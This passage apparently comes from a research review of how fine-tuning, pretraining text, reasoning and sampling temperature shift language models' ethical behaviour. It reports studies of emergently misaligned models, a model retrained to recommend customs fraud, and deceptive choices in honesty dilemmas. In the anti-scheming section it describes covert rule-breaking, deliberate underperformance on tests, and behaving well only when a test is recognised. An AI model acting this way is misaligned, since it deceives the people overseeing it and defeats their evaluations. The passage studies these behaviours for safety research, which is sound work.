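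Each combination had only one training run, so random variation in training may account for some of the gaps between models. The study's confidence intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

### Low rates at a single temperature

Even harmless training data can produce some misaligned answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on odd aesthetic preferences in one experiment and on scatological ones in another. They drew 150 answers to each of the eight questions. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9 per cent) were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) after the scatological training. The researchers compare these rates with 4.0 per cent for insecure code in another group's experiment, and with under 10 per cent for some Llama and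 Gemma models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports.

Lowering the temperature could remove nearly all of the misalignment behind a rate this low or almost none of it, depending on how the risk is spread across the eight questions. Suppose the published rate of 5.9 per cent holds at $T = 1$ and one token determines whether each answer is misaligned. If all eight questions carry the same risk, halving the temperature reduces the rate to about 0.4 per cent. If only one question carries any risk, it draws a misaligned answer 47 per cent of the time, and halving the temperature lowers the average only to 5.5 per cent.

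Domingues and colleagues sampled only at a temperature of 1, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

### Reversing the effect, and the form of the data

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that a few hundred harmless examples realigned an emergently misaligned model. Later work gives a reason to check what else a model learns from such examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 questions that each had both kinds of answer. At regular points in training, they sampled 50 replies to each of the eight standard questions, always at a temperature of 1.

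Harmful replies increased sharply during the rounds of training on risky advice. When training switched to safe advice, 40 examples were enough to remove most of the harmful replies, and another round of risky advice did not bring them back. The model appeared to have recovered quickly and become resistant to risky advice.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Much of the apparent moral change therefore came from answer length, an incidental feature of the data.

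Rao and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned model on StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, and found that it had not become much more willing to help with them. The model did give harmful answers to harmless questions, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the change.

The format of the training text can matter as much as its subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the internal activity of four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened patterns related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Amplifying a single pattern in an aligned model, with no further training, produced misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases. This amplification changes how the model calculates token scores, so it is neither training nor a decoding setting.

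They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. A likely reason is that the pairs show an assistant behaving badly, whereas a story about a villain need not have anything to do with the model's own role.

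### "Beyond Labels": an experiment that varied both factors

In *Beyond Labels*, Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024) varied both fine-tuning and temperature in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the design comes close to the ideal comparison of training and decoding settings.

The researchers took 5,000 statements about everyday conduct, labelled ethical or unethical in an existing dataset. Twelve people wrote a reason for each label. The researchers trained one version of each model on the labels alone and another on the labels and reasons together, making ten passes through 4,500 examples. They tested all versions on the other 500 statements at a temperature of 0.1. A majority vote of five people decided whether each model's explanations were good or bad.

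| Model and training | Correct labels (%) | Bad explanations (%) | Correct on a hate speech test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 36.4 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2 7B, labels | 62.8 | 38.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, labels and reasons | 89.4 | 9.4 | 78.8 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 45.4 | 35.4 | 54.7 |
| Mistral 7B, labels | 47.4 | 18.6 | 56.8 |
| Mistral 7B, labels and reasons | 82.2 | 12.2 | 59.6 |

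Training on labels and reasons raised accuracy by 53 percentage points in Llama-2 and 37 in Mistral. Training on labels alone raised it by 26 points in Llama-2 and only two in Mistral, so the gains depended heavily on whether the training examples included reasons.

These gains probably overstate the improvement in moral judgement, because learning to answer in the required form would by itself have raised accuracy. Both original models did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that many of their answers did not give a usable label. The hate speech results suggest the same, since Llama-2 labelled only 12 per cent of the items correctly, yet the human raters found fault with just 32.8 per cent of its explanations.

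The trained models may also have learned patterns particular to this dataset. Random forests, a much older statistical method, reached 78.6 per cent on the same task. Mistral's gain on the hate speech test, which it had not been trained for, was only five points.

Kabir and colleagues tested the versions trained on labels and reasons at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 and 1.9. They reported that accuracy generally fell as temperature rose, and that both models did best at 0.1. They plotted the results on a graph but did not state how much accuracy fell.

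Fine-tuning almost certainly had a larger effect than raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 would have had. To cancel the gain from fine-tuning, that increase would have to reduce Llama-2's accuracy from 89.4 to 36.4 per cent and Mistral's from 82.2 to 45.4. Raising the temperature pushes a choice between two labels towards even odds, so accuracy would normally level off near 50 per cent. It would fall well below that only if many answers had no usable label, which is unlikely at 0.7.

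The comparison between training and temperature is less certain over the whole range, up to 1.9. At that temperature, an answer can become nonsense before it gives a label. If most answers did, the loss from temperature could exceed the gain from training. The comparison cannot be settled without the values behind the graph or a count of unusable answers.

Kabir and colleagues also did not run the original models at the higher temperatures, so the results don't show whether training made the models more or less sensitive to temperature. An original model that consistently preferred wrong labels might have become more accurate as higher temperatures made its choices more random. They also chose the temperature and prompt that worked best for the fine-tuned versions and used them for every version, which gives training a further advantage.

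### Training towards profit

Fine-tuning can also make a model's moral choices worse. In *GreedLlama*, Yu, Huber and Tang (2024) trained Llama-2 on business advice that GPT-4 had written to put profit first. In one example, the assistant recommends misclassifying imports to reduce duties if the company can limit the risk of getting caught.

The researchers then gave the original and the retrained model 687 dilemmas with a clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones. They kept temperature at 0.4 and top-p at 0.9 for both, and GPT-4 graded the choices. The percentages below follow from their counts:

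| Dilemmas and model | Moral choice (%) | Immoral choice (%) | No choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, original | 86.9 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| Clear, retrained | 54.4 | 44.4 | 1.2 |
| Ambiguous, original | 65.1 | 9.9 | 25.0 |
| Ambiguous, retrained | 47.4 | 50.6 | 2.1 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the fall in moral choices, which was 32 points in the clear cases. Immoral choices rose more, by 42 points, because the retrained model also stopped declining to choose. The clear cases are better evidence because a grader has no firm basis for calling either option immoral in a truly ambiguous dilemma.

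Raising the temperature would have been unlikely to produce a change this large in the original model. If every clear dilemma had the same 2 per cent risk and one token decided the choice, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 would increase the risk to about 17 per cent. Reaching 44 per cent would take a temperature of about 7. This calculation ignores top-p, which would further reduce the effect of temperature, and it would not hold if the model reasoned at length before choosing.

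### Training towards harmlessness

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned five models on 178 questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, far fewer examples than "Beyond Labels" used. They used only the default decoding settings, including temperature.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 changed the most. Its share of correct answers rose from 56 to 100 per cent on harmlessness, from 50 to 95 on helpfulness and from 47 to 100 on honesty. These percentages imply only 19 to 25 test questions in each category, so each question is worth four or five percentage points. The researchers say they held the test questions out of training, but also that they trained the final versions on the entire dataset. If some test questions were among the training examples, the scores of 100 per cent partly reflect memorisation.

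GPT-4o started at 98 per cent on harmlessness, 93 on helpfulness and 92 on honesty, and gained little. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for safety. The same few examples therefore make "training" appear to matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in another.

The training also had unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues repeatedly offered Mistral ten dollars and asked how much it would put into a risky bet. The original model staked $5.65 on average, and the retrained model staked $1.05. When the researchers told the models to act as risk-lovers, the original model staked $8.16 and the retrained model staked nothing.

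Some of this apparent caution may be damage from the training. Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70 to 17 per cent after training, while the other four models showed no such drop. Whatever the cause, training on a few dozen examples per principle changed behaviour in a way that an explicit instruction could not reverse.

### When temperature could do the same work

Some improvements from moral fine-tuning don't require new moral knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three older models to match how groups of people divide over moral questions. One dataset contained pairs of actions, and the task was to pick the less ethical one. The other contained personal stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

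The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models instead of sampling answers. They measured how far these were from human opinion with cross-entropy, which penalises confidence in an answer few people share. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives both options equal probability always scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

| Questions | Model | Before training | After training |
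|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of actions | Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Pairs of actions | Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Pairs of actions | Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| Personal stories | Zephyr 7B | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Personal stories | Mistral 7B | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Personal stories | Llama 3 8B | 0.853 | 0.601 |

On pairs of actions, Zephyr and Mistral still scored slightly worse after training than a model that gives both actions equal probability. Raising the temperature far enough to flatten their probabilities would have matched that model's score of 0.693 without training. For Llama on personal stories, flattening alone would have achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement from training, and a well-chosen moderate temperature might have done better.

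Adjusting the temperature can rival training here because the score improves when a model's answers are less confident, but it cannot change which answer the model favours. In one comparison, Zephyr gave a 98 per cent probability that posting amateur piano music was less ethical than being angry with a distrustful boyfriend, while 80 per cent of the human annotators leaned towards the opposite answer.

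Training reduced the error by 5 to 32 per cent on a second measure, which models the spread of human answers in more detail. Some of that improvement could still come from better calibrated confidence.

### Changing the pretraining text

Before fine-tuning, a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how AI systems behave, much of it fiction and warnings. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects a model's own behaviour by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behaving well or badly. They describe this as the first controlled study of the question.

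Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

If a single token decides the choice, reducing the rate of the worse answer from 45 to 9 per cent by sampling alone would require lowering the temperature by a factor of almost 12, for example from 1 to below 0.09. This would work only because the original model already gave the better answer a slightly higher probability.

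The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues used had no reliable effect, even though they were also documents rather than questions with answers. This may be because the documents in the pretraining experiment were specifically about AI systems, or because the models were trained on them earlier, while still acquiring basic knowledge of the world. An experiment that used the same documents in both pretraining and fine-tuning could separate these explanations.

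The effect persists, so two models that receive identical post-training can still behave differently because of their pretraining data. However, the figures of 45 and 9 per cent give the difference after pretraining, and the gap narrowed after post-training.

### Following values through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) measured the values that models expressed at successive points in post-training and recorded the size and timing of each change. They did this because comparing only the first and last versions of a model doesn't show when its values changed.

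Bhatia and colleagues paid particular attention to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They used an artificial dataset that let them control which values the preferred answers expressed, and found that different preference optimisation algorithms led to different values in the model even when the data stayed the same.

This makes it hard to say in general which stage of post-training changes a model's values most. If two preference-optimisation algorithms have different effects with the same preference data, preference optimisation has no single effect to compare with that of fine-tuning on examples. A ranking of the stages would hold only for particular data and algorithms. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the stage that concentrated probability most differed between two sizes of the same model.

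The order of training also complicates the comparison. Preference optimisation usually starts from an already fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has moved the model most of the way towards the preferred values, preference optimisation has little left to change, even if it would have had a large effect on the original model.

### Deliberate changes and ordinary ones

Most of these researchers chose their training data to produce an effect. Companies rarely train a model to recommend customs fraud, so the 42-point rise in immoral choices is weak evidence of how much training makes two ordinary commercial models differ. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers, which is closer to routine fine-tuning, and those models hardly changed. On the other hand, Gupta and colleagues got misaligned answers in about one case in 20 after training on data that contained nothing malicious,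 so training can cause harm that nobody intended.

Differences between models that developers train for commercial reasons can still be large. In the teacher study, the rates of harmful replies from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct differed by 36 percentage points. That gap is as large as the effects of many deliberate changes, although QwQ's reasoning during the test may account for part of it.

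A large training effect does not show that temperature would have had a smaller effect on the same model. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades changed by 48 percentage points between temperatures of 0 and 0.6, slightly more than the change in immoral choices that Yu and colleagues produced by retraining Llama-2. Neither group tested both temperature and training on its model, and the tasks were different, so the two figures don't show which has the larger effect. A model that barely responds to temperature before fine-tuning may also respond strongly afterwards if the training makes two verdicts almost equally likely.

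## Experiments that switch reasoning on or train it

Researchers use three kinds of comparison to study how reasoning affects ethical behaviour. Some run the same model with reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning during use. Others compare a reasoning model with a different model that does not reason, but the two usually also differ in size, training data and safety training. A few compare one model before and after training it to reason about written rules. If the decoding settings stay fixed, this isolates the effect of the training, but it does not show whether that effect comes from the content of the rules or from the habit of reasoning about them.

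Switching reasoning on also makes answers longer, and providers may restrict the other settings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared five models with thinking on and off. Because Anthropic did not allow a temperature of 0 with extended thinking, the study ran Claude and GPT-5.5 at their providers' default temperatures and the other three models at 0. The amount of thinking also varied widely between models, from an average of 33 tokens per answer in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 in Qwen3.5-397B.

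### Switching reasoning on in one model

The clearest evidence that reasoning can improve behaviour concerns honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter, either straight after the question or after it had written some reasoning.

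Without reasoning, the six open-weight models already preferred the honest option in about 80 per cent of cases. Reasoning made them more honest, and the effect was generally larger when the researchers asked for 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning instead of one or four. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but its effort setting made almost no difference. These experiments tested what the models recommend, which may differ from what they would do as agents.

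Yuan and colleagues argue that the content of the reasoning cannot fully explain the change. They removed the final decision from a set of reasoning texts, half of which led to honest answers, and had another model predict it. The model identified about 97 per cent of the honest decisions and 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, and they call the second figure no better than chance. But a model guessing at random would predict deception equally often in both groups. This one predicted it for 53 per cent of the deceptive texts and only about 3 per cent of the honest ones, so the texts contained a good deal of information about the decision.

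On ordinary moral dilemmas, reasoning changed few verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* asked each question three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, then compared the majority answers. Across 100 scenarios, the verdict changed in 1 per cent each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these changes are probably noise, because some models gave inconsistent verdicts on up to seven scenarios even when the mode stayed the same. The ethical theory that models cited to justify their verdicts changed more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

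The study also reports that reasoning brought the models closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. However, the study selected those scenarios because the models disagreed with reasoning off, so asking again, even without reasoning, would tend to reduce any disagreement that came from chance. On the other 79 scenarios, where all the models had agreed, reasoning produced four new disagreements.

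Three of the five models became less likely to change their verdict when only a person's nationality, race or similar trait changed. DeepSeek's inconsistency rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent, and the rates for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 fell from 20 to 10 per cent. There were ten sets of scenarios, so DeepSeek was inconsistent on two fewer sets and the other two models on one fewer each.

Reasoning often has the opposite effect on cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game in which four players each hold 100 points and decide whether to contribute them. The contributions are doubled and split equally among all four players. Contributing therefore leaves a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered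 directly and in 33 per cent when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first.

That drop may depend on what the reasoning steps contained. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, a goal that was not in the game's instructions. When Li and Shirado instead switched on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in thinking mode, contributions fell only from 99 to 93 per cent.

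In two further comparisons, switching reasoning on hardly changed how often the model cooperated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through repeated games at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.3 per cent of decisions in one mode and 39.8 per cent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it.

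The largest reported effect comes from a much longer game. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it could see the last 80 rounds and gave only its decision, but its cooperation rate fell to 6.9 per cent when it had to reason in writing first. Cooperation fell by 77 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by 65 for Gemma-3-12B.

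These are worst cases, because Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest effect for each model. Llama's cooperation collapsed in the Trust Game, which tests whether players will rely on a partner who could take advantage of them. With the same memory and written reasoning, Llama cooperated in 100 per cent of decisions in the three other games.

### Comparing reasoning models with different models

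Differences tend to look larger when researchers compare separate models. Li and Shirado did both in the same experiment, with 100 trials for each combination of model and game:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Same model? | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contribution to the public good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | No | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
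| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | No | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Yes | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In every pair in the table, cooperation was lower with reasoning. In the public goods game, it changed least in the only pair that compared a model with itself. That is only one model, and GPT-4o cooperated much less when prompted to reason, so large changes can also happen within a model. Still, the table gives a reason not to attribute the whole gap between GPT-4o and o1 to reasoning.

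Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in a more complex game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. They could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave five or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions.

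A comparison within one reasoning model in the same study gave the opposite result. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The result for high effort comes from a single run, in which 30 per cent of contributions were still five tokens or fewer. Even so, average earnings per round fell from 43.7 tokens at low effort to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high, which is below the 40 that players would earn if nobody contributed. Punishments became more common relative to rewards as effort increased, which may explain the fall in earnings.

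Comparisons between generations of models are harder still to interpret. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with their reasoning successors Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They note that the two groups also differ in training data, reinforcement learning, size and safety tuning. Cooperation can rise or fall between generations. In the data that Affonso collected, it fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

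The choice of game can affect cooperation nearly as much as the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time in those repeated games, but in 96 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma. This gap of 88 percentage points is nearly as large as the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, whereas Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters and told the models how many rounds they would play.

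A model can also cooperate often without being concerned for others. De Melo and colleagues included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice even for a selfish player. The reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly, as players who understood the payoffs would, but the older models did not. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the game.

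### Training a model to reason about rules

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it acts. Here the rules prohibited scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the model's developers and users do not share. The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI's o3 was tested on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

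The comparison keeps the underlying model the same, so the training almost certainly caused the drop, but what the model learned is less clear. After training, its written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduces covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explains part of the improvement.

In an extreme case, training might teach a model only to recognise every test. Suppose the model acts covertly in 14 per cent of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 0.4 per cent when it does. If it recognises 7 per cent of tests before training, its measured rate is 13 per cent. Training would reduce the measured rate to 0.4 per cent, but the model would still act covertly in 14 per cent of real tasks that it did not mistake for tests. The actual experiment probably lies between this case and a complete change of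 behaviour.

The size of the drop alone does not prove that training achieved something a lower temperature could not. If one token decided each case and every scenario carried the same risk, dividing the temperature by about 2.9 would also reduce a 13 per cent rate to 0.4 per cent. However, o3 reasons at length before acting, so this calculation is a poor guide to how it would respond to a lower temperature.

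Liu and colleagues trained a model on a style of reasoning instead of a set of rules. They collected reasoning texts from the public goods game that looked ahead to long-term consequences, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them. The table shows how often the model cooperated when it could see the last 80 rounds, with written reasoning and a temperature of 0.7 in every case:

| Game | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
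|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (used in training) | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust Game | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |

The gains in the three games outside the training data suggest that the model learned something general, though not necessarily a way of reasoning. The researchers selected the texts for their style, but 98 per cent of them ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training it on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning would help to distinguish between these explanations.

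### How reasoning changes the effect of temperature

Longer reasoning gives random sampling more chances to change the text. If two runs of the same prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token, they would diverge about 3 per cent of the time over Claude Sonnet 4.6's 33 tokens and 93 per cent of the time over Qwen3.5's 2,639.

Different reasoning texts can still reach the same verdict. A model may change its tentative answer several times as it reasons, and if it abandons one answer more easily than the other, most long runs will end with the same answer. Yuan and colleagues explain the rise in honesty in roughly this way. They describe deceptive answers as "metastable", meaning that small disturbances tend to change them.

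Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They sampled five lines of reasoning per scenario at a temperature of 1, and found that resampling reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. But all five samples come from the same distribution, so switches from deceptive to honest should be as common as switches from honest to deceptive. If 80 per cent of answers are honest, there are only a quarter as many deceptive answers as honest ones, so the same number of switches makes the reversal rate for deceptive answers four times as high. Any rare answer would show a higher reversal rate for the same reason, even if it were the honest one.

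Their measurements inside the models avoid this problem. The researchers took pairs of reasoning texts that led to the same answer, recorded the model's internal state at the end of each, and moved in small steps along a path from one state to the other. In Gemma-3-12B, the probability of the shared answer dropped below one half on 31 of 192 paths between deceptive answers and on none of 192 paths between honest ones. In Qwen-3-4B, the probability never dropped below one half on either kind of path unless the researchers added noise.

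A small calculation shows what this kind of convergence would mean for temperature. Suppose a model starts out leaning towards deception. At $T = 1$, each sentence of reasoning has a 30 per cent chance of turning a deceptive leaning into an honest one and a 2 per cent chance of doing the reverse. If one token decides whether the leaning changes, the softmax formula gives the chances at other temperatures. The probability of a deceptive final answer is then:

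| Sentences of reasoning | T = 0 (%) | T = 0.5 (%) | T = 1 (%) | T = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 51 | 26 | 28 |
| 16 | 100 | 7 | 6 | 24 |
| 64 | 100 | 0.3 | 6 | 24 |

After four sentences, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes deception about twice as likely, because the model is slower to leave its deceptive starting point. After 64 sentences, the same change makes deception much rarer, because the model hardly ever returns to that point. Greedy decoding never leaves it. Like the earlier branching example, this shows that the lowest temperature is not always the safest.

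Whether reasoning makes a model more or less consistent between runs depends on how long it reasons and how much harder one leaning is to leave than the other. At $T = 0.5$, the runs disagree most after about four sentences of reasoning, when the two verdicts are almost equally likely, and agree almost completely after 64. If the two leanings were equally easy to leave, more reasoning would instead bring the verdicts closer to even odds.

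Repeated interaction can make small differences last, because an early defection stays visible in the record and gives the players a reason to retaliate. In one set of games with written reasoning, Liu and colleagues measured an average cooperation rate of 34 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points over three runs. This means roughly that the copies cooperated in most rounds of one run and hardly at all in the other two, although the temperature was 0.7 throughout.

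Testing these ideas requires varying reasoning and temperature together, which the experiments on honesty and cooperation above did not do. Jiang and colleagues varied both in their teacher study, but only for Qwen3-235B. Temperature changed the model's rate of harmful replies by about the same small amount with reasoning on or off, although the study's top-p of 0.7 and single reply per prompt could have hidden a difference.

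### Whether reasoning has a consistent ethical direction

On the evidence so far, reasoning does not reliably make models behave better or worse. It made them more honest in dilemmas where honesty had a downside, but less cooperative in several economic games. It also made Qwen3-235B more willing to play a harmful teacher. Within a single model, its effect on cooperation ranged from about 0.5 to 93 percentage points.

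One possible explanation is that reasoning gives more weight to whatever the prompt makes prominent. The long games partly support this. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds of the Trust Game with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, although the models were still reasoning in writing. The teacher study is also consistent with this explanation, since its prompts told the model to be a bad teacher and reasoning made it follow that instruction more often.

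The honesty experiments fit less well. Their prompts stated what honesty would cost in dollars but did not mention its benefits, yet reasoning still moved models towards the honest option. Post-training may have already made honesty the easier conclusion to reach. Yuan and colleagues studied only post-trained models and left open whether that training made deceptive answers less stable. Running the same dilemmas on checkpoints from before and after post-training would help answer this.

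## What deployed systems show

Outside researchers can rarely compare a commercial model before and after post-training, and they can change its decoding settings only as far as the provider allows. However, companies sometimes change a model's training, or accidentally break the software that picks its tokens, while many people are using it. These episodes are natural experiments on the effects of training and decoding.

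### What happens to a requested temperature

A program that uses a hosted model sends its prompt and settings to the provider through an application programming interface (API). Providers and models differ in how they handle the requested temperature.

OpenAI does not let users set the temperature of its newest models while they are reasoning. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells them to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so users can never adjust their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can also run without reasoning, and the restriction does not apply in that mode. The policy began with earlier models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried to set the temperature to 0.1 and got an error saying that the model supported only the default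 value of 1.

Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1 or a top-p of 0.99, and its thinking mode is always on, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values, though not a temperature of 0 while thinking. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that text generated with these other values may lack the company's watermark.

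A researcher who gets an error at least knows that the setting did not work. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, handles the same settings differently. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that a request to Claude Sonnet 5 will succeed if it includes a temperature, but the value has no effect. OpenRouter does the same for Claude Opus 4.7. A request that fails on Anthropic's own API can therefore appear to work through OpenRouter. In 2025, DeepSeek's API for its R1 reasoning model also accepted a temperature and ignored it without an error.

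DeepSeek also rescaled the temperature for a non-reasoning model. When it released an updated DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025, it explained that many users left the API's temperature at 1, while the model worked best at 0.3. The API therefore multiplied any requested value up to 1 by 0.3, and subtracted 0.7 from any value between 1 and 2. The table applies this rule to the earlier one-token example, in which a model violates 5 per cent of the time at a true temperature of 1:

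| Temperature requested | Temperature used | Violation rate without rescaling (%) | Violation rate with rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | Below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 19 | 9.4 |

A researcher who tried requested temperatures from 0 to 1 would almost certainly see no violations. Rescaling would hide less in the branching example, where most of the change happens at low temperatures. The violation rate there would still rise from 0 to 43 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without rescaling.

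### Sweeps in which nothing varied

If a service ignores the temperature setting, a sweep from 0 to 1 repeats the same experiment at each value. The results will still differ a little by chance, so they can look like evidence that temperature has little or no effect.

This may explain GPT-5's flat curve in the insider-trading experiment by Libert and colleagues. According to a user's table in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but a separate non-reasoning version of GPT-5 accepts them. If Libert and colleagues used a reasoning version, intermediate software probably dropped the temperature setting, in which case the flat curve is no evidence that GPT-5 is insensitive to temperature. The absence of violations would still be evidence of how GPT-5 behaves at its default setting.

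The violation rates of DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B changed far more than chance would explain, so some version of the requested temperature must have reached those two models. If a provider scaled it down, the steep rise at low settings happened at temperatures even lower than the published ones.

In their teacher study, Jiang and colleagues ran eight of the 14 models on their own server, where they controlled the sampling software. They used official APIs for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and the two modes of Qwen3-235B. Their appendix on decoding lists the temperatures they requested but does not discuss how the APIs handled them.

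If DeepSeek ignored the setting for R1, the differences between R1's five sets of results are due to chance. Claude 3.7 probably ran as requested, because its thinking mode was presumably off. Anthropic required at least 1,024 tokens for that mode, and Jiang and colleagues capped replies at 512.

The study's main finding about temperature does not depend on how the APIs handled the setting, because the eight local models also showed only small changes.

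A researcher can check whether a service applies the requested temperature by repeatedly asking the model for something random, such as a digit. In Gu and colleagues' study, the post-trained Qwen3-8B gave its most common digit 66 per cent of the time when asked for a random one. At a temperature of 0, it should give that digit nearly every time. If the service ignored the setting and sampled at a temperature of 1, the chance of getting that digit 20 times in a row would be about 1 in 4,000.

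These restrictions also make it harder to separate the effects of temperature from those of reasoning. Suppose a researcher tests GPT-6 Luna at temperature 0 with reasoning off, then switches reasoning on. OpenAI then controls the temperature, so it may change too, and any difference in behaviour could come from either change.

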